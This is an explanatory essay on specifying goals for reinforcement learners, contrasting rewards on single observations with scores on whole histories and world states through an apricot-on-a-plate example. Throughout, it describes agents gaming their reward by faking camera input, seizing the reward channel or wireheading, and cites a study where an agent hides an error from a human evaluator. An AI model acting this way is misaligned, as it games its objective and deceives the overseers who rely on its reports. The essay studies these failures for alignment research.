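# Can Goals Be Defined in Terms of Observations? Specifying Objectives for a Reinforcement Learner

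## What are observations, histories and goals for a reinforcement learner?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error. An agent chooses actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes agents that play backgammon and Go, steer simulated gliders through rising air, and choose which offers a bank's website displays.

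A program that plays a board game sees the whole board, which is enough to tell whether it has won. In other settings, an agent's observations may not show whether it has achieved what its designers want. A cleaning robot, for example, gets readings from a few sensors, but its owner wants the whole floor clean, including the part under the sofa. Can a designer define such a goal about the world purely in terms of the readings that reach the agent? The question is harder than it looks because the agent's own actions help determine those readings.

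### The loop

Agent and environment interact in discrete time steps. The agent acts, the action changes something in the world, and the sensors deliver a new observation, on which the agent bases its next action. An observation is whatever the sensors deliver at one time step, such as a camera frame or a row of temperatures. Sutton and Barto write the exchange as an alternating sequence of actions A and observations O:

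A₀, O₁, A₁, O₂, A₂, O₃, …

The history, Hₜ = A₀, O₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ, is the part of this sequence up to the latest observation. It contains everything the agent could know about the past without information from outside the sequence.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), a paper about which goals a reward can express, defines the environment as a function that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next observation. It defines a policy as a function that takes a history, including the newest observation, and returns probabilities for the next action. Multiplying these probabilities across all the steps of a history gives the probability of that history. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing one of the probability distributions over histories that the environment allows.

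Neither function includes the world state, which is how things are in the environment, whether or not the agent can sense them. The sensors of a robot or an animal give only partial information about the world state, since some objects are behind other objects, behind the agent, or miles away.

In the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat a robot's sensors as part of the environment, along with its motors and mechanical linkages. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. They place the computation of the reward there for the same reason, since it defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to set it at will. The agent cannot set a camera's output at will either, but it can affect that output through its actions, for example by pushing the camera over.

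### When the state is hidden

The simplest mathematical model of the loop, the Markov decision process (MDP), avoids the difficulty by assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that an MDP's state contains all the information needed to predict the next reward and the next state, and that the agent observes this state directly at every step. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment still has such a state, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on it.

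Formally, a POMDP has a hidden state Xₜ and a table of probabilities p(x′, o | x, a), which gives the chance that action a, taken in state x, leads to state x′ and produces observation o. The agent never receives Xₜ. What it can compute is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every action and observation:

new belief in i = Σₓ b(x) p(i, o | x, a) / Σₓ Σₓ′ b(x) p(x′, o | x, a)

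Here b(x) is the old belief in state x. Suppose a closed cupboard contains an apricot with probability 0.5, and a smell detector beeps 80% of the time when there is an apricot and 20% of the time when there is none. After one beep, the belief in an apricot is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.8.

The calculation is easy because the example supplied the 80% and the 20%. Sutton and Barto stress that the update requires complete knowledge of the environment's internal workings. They do not recommend the approach as a route to artificial intelligence, because its assumptions and the computation it requires scale badly. The agent's belief is about an apricot only because somebody told the agent how apricots affect the detector. An agent that had to learn its model from beeps alone would have no variable already labelled "apricot".

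The word "state" has a second use in this literature. Sutton and Barto use it for a summary that the agent computes from its history, and they require that any two histories with the same summary give the same probabilities for the next observation, whatever the next action. Such a summary keeps everything in the history that would help to predict observations. It may well omit facts about the world that make no difference to any observation the agent could ever receive, even though a designer might care about them. Predictive state representations, a family of methods, do without hidden states and describe the agent's situation by the probabilities of certain future sequences of actions and observations. Sutton and Barto think such a description is arguably easier to learn, because the agent can check it against data. From here on, "world state" means the hidden state, not the agent's summary.

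### AIXI

A POMDP agent needs to start with the right model, whereas AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts with every computable model. At each step it receives a percept, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes as an observation in the narrow sense paired with a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how the environment turns actions into percepts. It gives exponentially more weight to simpler hypotheses, meaning those that shorter programs can describe. As percepts come in, hypotheses that predicted them badly lose weight. AIXI then looks ahead over all the actions it could take and all the percepts that might follow, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all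 computable environments, weighted by simplicity, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in each individual environment.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the weights. AIXI is useful for theory because when it behaves badly in a thought experiment, the cause can't be a lack of memory or computing time. Its definition also makes the agent's goal explicit. The hypotheses are programs that output percepts, and AIXI ranks its actions only by the reward component of that output, whatever the programs may represent internally. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat this as a limitation and extend AIXI to other goals, partly because alignment researchers may want a goal that the user can specify.

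### Four things to score

A designer who wants to give an agent a goal has to decide what to score. The cleaning robot's owner could send it a number from a phone app. This number is a reward signal, and the robot receives it as part of its observation. For an observation reward, the designer would instead write a rule that scores only the dirt sensor's current reading. For a history utility, the rule would score the full log of the robot's movements and sensor readings. For an environmental goal, the score would depend on whether the floor is in fact clean, which is part of the world state and which no sensor has to report.

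Something outside the agent computes a reward signal and sends it in, whereas a designer can build an observation reward into the agent. This difference is easy to miss, and it hardly affects the mathematics of learning. In their account of partial observability, Sutton and Barto assume for convenience that the reward is a known function of the observation, and add that it may just be one component of the observation.

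Authors do not agree on names for any of these. The two most common terms, "reward function" and "utility function", each refer to different items on the list in different works. The essay *Utility versus Reward function*, which is about when the two are interchangeable, uses "reward function" for what other authors would call a "utility function".

| What receives the score | Term | Names in the literature |
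|---|---|---|
| A number inside the observation | reward signal | "external reward signal" in Wyeth and Hutter |
| The current observation | observation reward | "reward function" in Bowling and colleagues, who let it depend on the current action as well |
| The whole history | history utility | "utility function" in Wyeth and Hutter; "reward function" in *Utility versus Reward function* |
| The world state | environmental goal | "utility function" in *Utility versus Reward function*; expected "reward" for a state and an action in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where the agent sees the state |

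A score for histories and a score for worlds are different objects, so a reader who meets the claim that "utility functions" solve some problem with rewards has to check which row the author means. In *Utility versus Reward function*, a world includes the agent's complete record of observations, since the agent is part of the world. A score for worlds can therefore always reproduce a score for histories by depending only on that record. The claim that a score for histories can always reproduce a score for worlds needs a separate argument.

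The same essay points out that even an agent whose utility function is about worlds can only follow policies that map histories to actions, because its only information about the world, apart from its prior assumptions, comes from its observations. A goal about the world gives the agent no extra information, but it does change which policy counts as best.

Designers also observe the world through sensors. Bowling and colleagues distinguish "subjective goals", where the agent can find the reward in its observation or compute it from that observation, from "objective goals", where an outside observer supplies the reward. In their formalism, even an objective goal consists of preferences over the *designer's* observations, which may include things the agent never sees. This may be reasonable for their purposes, since they want to know when a reward can represent a preference at all, but the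 goal is still about observations of the floor, the cupboard or the plate rather than the objects themselves.

The same gap exists in animals. As Sutton and Barto point out, an animal cannot observe its own evolutionary fitness, so fitness cannot serve as its reward signal. Animals' reward signals respond instead to observable predictors of fitness, for example to certain tastes rather than to nutritional value. Relying on these predictors works well enough in environments like those where the animals evolved, but can do harm in others.

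### The apricot on the plate

The standard statement of the problem for AI is *Environmental goals*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the explanatory website Arbital. In its example, the designer wants the agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera pointed at the room, and a reward signal from a person who presses a button when they see an apricot on the plate.

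As long as the button is pressed exactly when an apricot is on the plate, learning to obtain the reward is the same as learning to put an apricot there. Yudkowsky lists four ways this could fail. The agent might make fake apricots that fool the person, get control of the button, alter the connection between the button and the signal it receives, or take over the reward channel directly. He attributes all four to the designer having built or trained the agent to make a certain percept occur, which is not the same event as an apricot being on the plate. The designer assumed there was only one effective way to get the reward, but a more capable agent has others.

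Yudkowsky also sketched a formal toy version, which was untested when he wrote the entry. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complicated percept S, which corresponds to the camera, and a simple one R, the reward. During training, the designers restrict the agent to a narrow range of actions that can change only E₁ to Eₘ. While the other variables stay at zero, R matches E₁ perfectly. The designers then widen the range, and the agent can get reward more easily by changing some of the remaining variables, without producing an apricot. Yudkowsky expects that an agent trained by current methods would make apricots at first and switch to the easier route later. He wants an agent that keeps working on E₁ and uses its wider range of actions to do so more effectively. This requirement rules out the simple solution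 of having the agent stop learning when training ends.

For realism, he also requires that the agent can at some point interfere with S, for instance by putting a television screen in front of the camera. Otherwise, an agent could appear to solve the problem when it had only relied on some feature of the picture that happened to be always accurate in the toy world.

Yudkowsky gives the case no probabilities, so it helps to invent some. Remove the person and the button, and leave the agent with just the camera. The plate is empty, the lens is clear, and the agent takes one action:

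- It can try to place an apricot on the plate. This succeeds with probability 0.9, and the camera then shows the apricot. If it fails, the camera shows an empty plate.
- It can tape a photograph of an apricot on a plate over the lens. The camera then shows an apricot with probability 0.99, and the plate stays empty.
- It can do nothing, and the camera shows an empty plate.

The world state here consists of what is on the plate and what is on the lens. The observation is one of two pictures, and the designer's goal depends only on what is on the plate.

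The example contains two separate problems. The first is aliasing, which means that different world states produce the same observation. For instance, a real apricot under a clear lens and an empty plate behind a photograph give the agent the same picture. The second is input tampering, which means that the agent changes what its sensors report without bringing about the state the designer meant them to report. The agent does this with the tape, and it could do it without limit if it had a delusion box, a formal device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

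## Can a reward for what the agent sees right now express a goal about the world?

The simplest way to give the apricot agent a goal is to write a rule that scores each camera picture as it arrives. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the essay *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019) that perhaps no such rule gets designers what they want. His claim is about observation rewards, which he calls Markovian, and applies to agents that plan far ahead, can work out the best policy for a given reward, and cannot see the whole world at once.

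Turner assumes a perfect grader so that the argument doesn't depend on badly written reward rules. A wise and decent person looks at one picture from the agent's camera, thinks about it for as long as necessary, and gives it a rating, which becomes the reward. Even this person may not be able to tell from the picture what is actually happening. A completely black picture could come from a dark room or a covered lens, and a picture of people dying could be real or a perfect fake.

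Turner contrasts this with grading a "universe-history", a complete account of everything that happens in the world. There the grader could simply give 1 to every account that leads to something better than the present and 0 to the rest. (This is a much larger object than the agent's own history.)

### Many states, one picture

The grader's difficulty is aliasing, which occurs when different states produce the same observation. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) writes obs(s) for the observation that state s produces. If obs(s) = obs(s′), any observation reward f gives the two states the same score, because f(obs(s)) = f(obs(s′)). If the designer values s and s′ differently, f is wrong about at least one of them. The world is fully observable if no two states share an observation.

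The same paper reserves a special observation, a tick mark, for goal states. A designer could then give the tick a reward of 1 and every other observation 0, and aliasing would no longer matter. The designer of the apricot agent has no such observation, because a photograph of an apricot placed over the lens produces the same image as the fruit itself.

An agent can achieve some goals without ever observing any sign of it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will usually not see the result when it happens, and may never see it.

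Aliasing is also common in ordinary robotics, where nobody is trying to fool a camera. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, studied neural networks that score a robot's camera images against an instruction. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots and labelled separately what had happened and whether each view showed enough to judge it. Over a third of the single views gave only partial or insufficient evidence. None of the 27 evaluators they tested could report that a view was insufficient. Most of the evaluators that compared two pictures at a time reported progress even when a view showed nothing relevant to the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on rewards computed from robot video, also lists ambiguous object states in incomplete views among the recurring errors of such models.

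An evaluator that could output "cannot tell" would be useful to a person checking the robot's work. It would help a reinforcement learner less, because the learner needs a number for every picture, including the black one. If the black picture scores higher than what the agent can get by working, the agent does best to cover the lens. If it scores very low, the agent will avoid dark rooms, including any where there is work to do.

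The grader might try to get round this by averaging, and score each picture by how good the world probably is when the camera shows it. But that probability depends on the agent's policy. In the apricot example, if the agent always tries to place the fruit, an apricot picture means a real apricot every time. If the agent always tapes up the photograph, it never does. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide between the two, the picture is genuine with probability

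(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

The grader has to set the score first, and the agent then chooses its policy in response. A score that was accurate for one policy can therefore become inaccurate once the agent starts to maximise it.

### One reward, several rooms

Turner's main example is a reward proportional to the number of blue pixels in the picture the agent sees. If the agent can show itself a solid blue image forever, it earns more by doing that than by looking at blue objects. The reward produces an agent that looks at blue objects if the designer has built the world so that there is no other way to get blue pixels. Nobody can tell from the reward rule alone which behavior will result. Turner concludes that alignment is "a property of a reward function in an environment".

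Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised the argument with a variant in which the designer wants the agent to gather all the blue blocks in a room. Rewarding blue in the observations might work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but it works badly if the agent also has a brush and blue paint.

In an invented example, a camera high on the wall points at one corner and takes 10,000-pixel pictures. Each of ten blue blocks covers 400 pixels once it is in the corner. An agent that can only push blocks along the floor does best by pushing all ten into the corner, for 4,000 blue pixels. An agent with blue paint can get 10,000 by painting everything in view, without moving the blocks. Even without paint, an agent that can lift a block and reach the camera could fill the picture by pressing the block against the lens. So Shah's harmless room is harmless only if the lens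 is out of reach, a detail a designer could easily overlook.

In the paint case, much of the fault lies with the rule, which counts pixels without distinguishing paint from blocks. A careful grader could see from the picture that the corner is full of paint, so a better rule would fix the problem. But no rule that judges single pictures could tell an apricot from a perfect photograph of one, because both would produce the same picture.

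Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured the effect of the environment in a case where the picture did contain the information. They trained a simulated robot to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby, using Robometer, a published reward model that scores eight frames from each attempt. The reward model stayed fixed across three arrangements, which differed in where the target stood and which decoys were present. They theorised that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace, so they could use the robot's behaviour before training to predict the result. They predicted that one arrangement would teach the robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. This supports Turner's point that the reward alone does not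 determine what the agent will learn, though it is not a case of aliasing, because the cubes Robometer misjudged were visible.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a parallel result for agents that see everything. They showed that a task can be expressible by some reward in each of several environments, even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. They infer that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. Their tasks are sets or orderings of behaviours rather than conditions of the world, so the theorem does not prove Turner's claim, but it does suggest that a designer would still need to know the environment even if the agent had better sensors.

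### The apricot calculation

The one-action apricot example is small enough to check every possible observation reward. The camera can show only two pictures, so an observation reward consists of two numbers: f₁ for a picture of an apricot on the plate and f₀ for a picture of an empty plate. The expected rewards are:

- placing the apricot: 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₀
- taping up the photograph: 0.99f₁ + 0.01f₀
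- doing nothing: f₀

Placing beats the photograph if 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₀ > 0.99f₁ + 0.01f₀, which simplifies to f₀ > f₁. Placing beats doing nothing if 0.9f₁ + 0.1f₀ > f₀, which simplifies to f₁ > f₀. These conditions contradict each other, so no observation reward makes placing the apricot better than both alternatives. If f₁ and f₀ are equal, all three actions tie.

| Action | Apricot on plate? | Reward if f₁ = 1, f₀ = 0 | Reward if f₁ = 0, f₀ = 1 | Reward if f₁ = f₀ = 1 |
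|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the apricot | 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Tape up the photograph | never | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Do nothing | never | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The result also follows from considering an agent that never touches the fruit. It tapes up the photograph with probability 10/11 and does nothing with probability 1/11. Its camera shows an apricot with probability 10/11 × 0.99 = 0.9, the same as for an agent that tries to place the apricot. The two agents therefore have the same expected reward under any observation reward. So the expected reward for placing is always a weighted average of those for taping up the photograph and doing nothing, and can't exceed the larger of the two.

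The same reasoning gives a general test for one-step problems with finitely many actions and observations. By the separation theorem for convex sets, some observation reward makes an action strictly best exactly when no random mixture of the other actions produces the same probabilities of observations. The test depends only on what the agent can do and what its sensors would then show, not on the designer's values.

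The result depends on the numbers. If the photograph produced an apricot picture only 80% of the time, perhaps because the tape often slips, then the obvious reward of f₁ = 1 and f₀ = 0 would work, because placing would earn 0.9, the photograph 0.8 and doing nothing 0. Observation rewards fail in the original example because faking the picture is more reliable than doing the job, so the calculation does not show that they always fail. This is partly why Turner assumes a smart, farsighted agent, which is more likely to find a fake that earns more reward than doing the job.

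### Whether a suitable reward exists

Turner argues in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* that there might be no reward function whose optimal policy does good things. He clarified this in reply to a commenter who had read him roughly as saying that designers will reward the wrong things. A designer who has picked a bad reward can look for a better one, but in the apricot example no better one exists.

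His reply adds a more extreme case, in which the designer may use only weighted sums of the camera's red, green and blue values. Turner claims that giving any of these rewards to AIXI, except the one that is always zero, "leads to doom". He does not prove this, but such rewards are poor at expressing goals. A weighted sum is highest when every value with a positive weight is at its maximum and every value with a negative weight is at its minimum. A still image that has nothing to do with apricots or people therefore earns the highest reward, and an agent that could put a screen in front of its camera would get the most reward by displaying that image permanently.

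Shah agreed that designers should avoid rewards defined on observations. He saw the argument as a more general version of the worry about wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. In his view, the argument applies even to an AI that cannot wirehead, as long as it is capable enough to find an unintended way to get high reward. The agent with the paintbrush is an example, because it does not tamper with the camera or the scoring rule.

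Turner no longer endorses the essay's framing of rewards as specifying goals, and argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward instead shapes a network's internal workings during training. The apricot calculation is still valid, because it only determines which action is optimal under a given reward, not whether trained systems behave like optimal agents.

### Where the argument stops applying

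Turner himself lists several exceptions. He says that if the agent observes the full state, there is always a reward on observations whose only optimal policy is a desirable one. This follows from a theorem that assumes a deterministic world with finitely many states. But full observability requires more than a good camera. The tape on the lens would have to produce an observation that nothing else produces, which the designer could then give a low score.

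Even then, a reward for the present moment can't express every goal. Abel and colleagues describe a task with two states and two actions, in which the agent should take a different action in each state but may choose which action goes with which state. For both choices to be optimal, the reward has to make the two actions equally good in each state, so taking the same action in both states is optimal too. The goal "an apricot is on the plate" makes no such demand on the pattern of behaviour, so a designer with full observability could still express it.

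Turner also expects the problem to ease when observations are rich. In the mixture test, a mixture has to match only one probability when there are two possible pictures, but it has to match the probabilities of all the pictures when there are millions. If the edge of the photograph were visible, the designer could give that picture zero reward, and placing would score highest, at least until the agent learned to trim the photograph.

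A reward could also depend on several recent observations together. Agents that play Atari games often receive the last four frames. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example where this would help. An agent sees only which area of a building it is in, and it earns a reward for sitting on a sofa only if it has already been to the toilet. The current observation doesn't show whether it has, but a long enough window of observations would include the earlier visit. Turner thinks his argument holds unless the window is "ridiculously large". With a short window, the frames that show the agent taping up the photograph soon drop out, and the false picture keeps earning reward at every later step. If the window never drops anything, the observation reward becomes a history utility.

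His last exception is for training methods that do not score single observations. In deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, people compare recordings of stretches of behaviour. Iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training scheme, updates the agent using information about its policy. Both can use evidence that a single observation lacks, but the people giving feedback may still not see enough. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a human evaluator compares two recordings of an agent running commands to install graphics drivers. An error occurs in both, but the agent hides it in one, and the evaluator prefers that one. The paper models what the evaluator believes and works out which goals are consistent with the feedback. In some of its examples this removes all ambiguity about the goal, but in others some ambiguity remains no matter how much of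 this feedback the evaluator gives.

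## Can a score for the agent's whole history express such a goal?

A score for the agent's whole history can make placing the apricot the best action, because the history lists the agent's actions as well as the pictures. No score for a single picture can do this. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, proved in *Utility versus Reward function* that if an agent acts for a fixed number of steps, then for any score on worlds there is a score on histories under which the same policies are best.

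### Averaging over the worlds behind a history

Since the agent's record is part of the world, each world contains exactly one complete history. Many different worlds can contain the same one. To score a complete history h, Armstrong averages the designer's utility U over all the worlds w that contain it, and gives more weight to the likelier ones:

score(h) = Σ_w P(w | h) U(w)

An agent that maximises the expected score also maximises the expected utility, because averaging utility within each history and then across histories gives the same result as averaging it over all the worlds at once.

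Two worlds that share a history get the same score, even if the designer values them very differently. This is still aliasing, but it does no harm here because the agent has the same information in both worlds at every step, so no policy could have treated them differently.

The argument requires P(w | h) to be the same for every policy. This holds if the policy affects the world only through the agent's actions, because a complete history lists all of them. It would not hold if somebody read the agent's program and left an apricot on the plate because of what they read. The probability of w given only a single picture can depend on the policy, which is why averaging could not make a reward for single pictures work.

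In the one-action apricot example, a history consists of one action and one picture, and the designer's utility is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise. The score of a history is then the probability that there is an apricot on the plate, given that history.

| History | Probability, given the action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Place the apricot, see an apricot | 0.9 | 1 |
| Place the apricot, see an empty plate | 0.1 | 0 |
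| Tape up the photograph, see an apricot | 0.99 | 0 |
| Tape up the photograph, see an empty plate | 0.01 | 0 |
| Do nothing, see an empty plate | 1 | 0 |

Placing the apricot has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, while the photograph and doing nothing both get 0.

The same method works when the agent never sees whether it achieved its goal, as with the malaria donor. Her history includes the gift, so we can score that history by the probability that such a gift saves a life.

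### What the designer has to know

The calculation works only if the history includes the actions. If the log held only pictures, placing the fruit and taping up the photograph would produce the same entry at least 90% of the time, and the designer would again be choosing two numbers. In a longer task, earlier pictures could partly make up for the missing actions, since the camera might film the gripper approaching with the photograph. But the camera would not record this if the agent switched it off first.

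It also needs beliefs about how the world works, because P(w | h) is part of the score. Suppose a prankster may have stuck a photograph of an apricot over the lens. If the probability of this is 0.2, an agent that tries to place an apricot on the plate sees one with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. A real apricot is on the plate with probability 0.9, so the right score for "place the apricot, see an apricot" is 0.9 / 0.92, or about 0.98. If the probability of a prank is 0.5, the right score for the same history is 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95. The scores differ because the beliefs differ, even though the designer's goal is the same.

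Here the error would hardly matter, because placing still has the higher expected score. It matters more when the beliefs about taping are wrong. Suppose the model behind the score is based on a thousand episodes in which nobody covered the lens and a picture of an apricot always meant there was an apricot. The model might then assign a probability of 0.95 to there being an apricot after the history "tape up the photograph, see an apricot". The expected score for taping becomes 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94, compared with 0.9 for placing, so taping up the photograph is again the agent's best choice.

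What the agent does next depends on whose beliefs the score uses. If the designer fixed the 0.95 in advance, the agent may still tape up the photograph after learning exactly what a photograph is, because the number in the formula has not changed. If the score uses the agent's current beliefs, the number drops to 0 once the agent understands photographs, and the agent goes back to placing fruit. Using current beliefs seems clearly better, but then the designer cannot write the score down before the agent has a model, and also needs a way to find the apricot in that model once it exists.

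A table of scores would avoid the need for a model inside the agent, but it is practical only in tiny problems. With three actions and two possible pictures, there are 6 combinations per step, so there are over 60 million histories of ten steps. For larger problems, the designer needs a rule that computes the score, such as Bill Hibbard's utility formula, which the agent evaluates on its learned model.

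Armstrong adds that his equivalence holds only for logically omniscient agents, which work out every probability exactly. He thinks that in practice utilities are most useful when the designer knows which outcomes are ideal, and rewards are most useful when the designer knows the best local moves. The apricot designer knows which outcomes are ideal.

A commenter on his essay imagined a world of happier people that an agent could reach only by killing the present population and replacing it. If the agent's score depended only on the final world, it might carry out the replacement and then erase its memory of the killing. The reply was that erasing the memory helps only an agent that wants to *believe* its expected utility is high. Making the utility depend on the whole course of events would also solve the commenter's moral problem, because the killing could then count against the outcome.

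### Paying the score out step by step

Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for a reward at every step, not one score at the end. Armstrong's essay also gives a way to convert the score into such rewards. The designer picks any policy as a default and, at each step, calculates the expected utility if the agent were to follow that default from then on. The reward for each step is the change in this expected utility.

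In the apricot example, suppose the default is to place the fruit. The expectation starts at 0.9. If the agent places the apricot and sees it, the expectation rises to 1 and the reward is 0.1. If it fails, tapes up the photograph or does nothing, the expectation falls to 0 and the reward is −0.9. The expected reward for placing is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and for both alternatives it is −0.9. All three values are 0.9 lower than before, so the ranking is the same. With "do nothing" as the default, the expectation would have started at 0 and the values would not have shifted. The default doesn't affect the ranking because the changes in expectation add up to the final utility minus the starting expectation, which the agent cannot affect.

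This can break down if there is no last step. In Armstrong's counterexample, applied here to the lens, the agent chooses forever between leaving the lens alone and taping over it. The utility is 1 if it always leaves the lens alone and 0 if it ever tapes over it. If the default policy is to tape over the lens at every step, the expected utility under that policy is always 0, however long the agent has left the lens alone, because the policy would tape over it at the next step. The expectation never changes, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either action. A fixed number of steps would avoid this problem. If the agent never taped over the lens, the expectation would rise from 0 to 1 after the final step, because the default policy would have no steps left in which to tape over it.

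The example depends on an unlucky default, so it is less damaging than it may look. If the default is to leave the lens alone forever, the expectation starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the agent first uses tape. The agent then receives a penalty for taping, and the recipe works.

For some goals, no choice of default works, at least if rewards are bounded and discounted, meaning that later rewards count for less and less. One example is the goal of checking the plate infinitely often. Two histories that match for a very long time earn almost the same discounted total. For any history in which the agent eventually stops checking, there is another that matches it for as long as we like before the agent resumes checking and never stops. If every history with infinitely many checks earned the maximum, the history in which the agent stopped would have to earn it too. So no bounded, discounted reward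 makes exactly the histories with infinitely many checks optimal. A designer might not mind, because rewarding each check makes checking at every step the best policy, and that policy achieves the goal.

The rewards may also have to grow without bound even when the utility is bounded, as Armstrong shows. If the designer's utility for an action is multiplied by 0.9 with each step of delay, but the agent discounts its rewards by 0.5 per step, the rewards have to grow by a factor of 1.8 per step to compensate. After twenty steps they are more than 100,000 times as large as at the start.

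### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward may depend on.

Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a preference between probability distributions over histories. They start from four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used in the 1940s:

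- Any two distributions are comparable, though the verdict may be indifference.
- Preferences do not run in a circle.
- If A is at least as good as B, this stays true when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option.
- If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference satisfies all four conditions exactly when it matches the expected value of some utility function on histories. The reward hypothesis then follows almost immediately, because the reward for each step can be the resulting change in utility. But computing this reward requires a complete memory of the history, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent or observer may not be able to compute it at all.

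Even these axioms exclude some goals that sound sensible, such as getting one thing as often as possible while keeping the average of another within a limit. In an example adapted from the same paper, the designer wants an apricot on the plate as often as possible, provided that the plate breaks at most half the time. A careful method yields an apricot half the time and a broken plate half the time. A reckless method always yields both, so it exceeds the limit and the designer prefers the careful one. Now suppose the agent first tosses a coin and does nothing if it comes up tails. The careful method then yields an apricot a quarter of the time, while the reckless method yields one half the time and breaks the plate half the time, which is within the limit. The designer now prefers the reckless method. The only change was to mix both options with the same third one, so no history utility can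 represent these preferences.

To get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Write u for the utility and put one step t in front of two possible continuations, A and B. The axiom requires that

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. An initial step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it must not reverse the difference or create one where there was none. They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when there is a reward r with u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h), which is a sum of rewards with a discount that can vary from step to step.

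Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had derived a similar formula from an axiom they call memorylessness, under which a shared past does not affect which of two futures is better. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom if γ(t) can be any non-negative number.

A small change to the apricot example violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the designer wants a *washed* apricot, but washed and unwashed fruit look the same on camera. Without a wash, placing the apricot and doing nothing are both worth 0. After a wash, placing it is worth 1 and doing nothing is still worth 0. The left side of the equation is then 1 and the right side is γ(t) × 0, so no γ(t) satisfies it. A history utility can express this goal by requiring a wash before the placing, but a reward for the latest step cannot.

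The usual remedy is to add some memory to what the agent observes, such as a light on the robot that stays on once it has washed the fruit. The designer could then reward the robot for placing the fruit while the light is on. Bowling and colleagues mention that adding such information resolves some of the known counterexamples. In the apricot example, however, the light also gives the agent one more sensor to interfere with, since a robot that could switch it on without washing anything would get the same reward for less work.

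Abel and colleagues studied the question in terms of behaviour, for agents that see the full state. One of their tasks is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent sees only its position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no reward for single steps makes those four better than all the others. Whether a step to the left is acceptable depends on the agent's earlier steps, which its position does not show.

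They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that takes any finite environment and any such task and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They applied it to small random environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not much like the goals of real designers, so the exact shares mean little, but the results do suggest that the failures are not confined to hand-picked examples.

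Bowling and colleagues object to some of the other examples. In one, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so by Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal, neither policy can be better than the other. Their objection seems right for a designer who cares about what happens in the world.

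### Agents with an endless future

A designer who doesn't need step-by-step rewards could give the agent a utility function over whole histories. Wyeth and Hutter do this for AIXI. Their agent keeps AIXI's mixture of computable hypotheses and its unlimited lookahead, but it maximises the expected utility of its whole history, so the environment need not send any reward.

They have to restrict the utility because over an infinite future there may be no best policy. In their example, the agent receives a single reward, the first time it takes a certain action. If that happens at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t. Taking the action at step 10 earns 0.9, taking it at step 100 earns 0.99, and never taking it earns 0. The agent should take the action eventually, but whatever step it picks, it would have earned more by waiting one more step.

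Wyeth and Hutter avoid this by requiring the utility to be continuous. The first n steps of a history can continue in many ways, and the best and worst scores among these continuations must both approach the score of the history itself as n grows. Events in the very distant future can therefore make only a tiny difference. The utility in the ripening apricot example isn't continuous, because after any number of steps of waiting the final score could still be 0 or close to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy always exists for continuous utilities.

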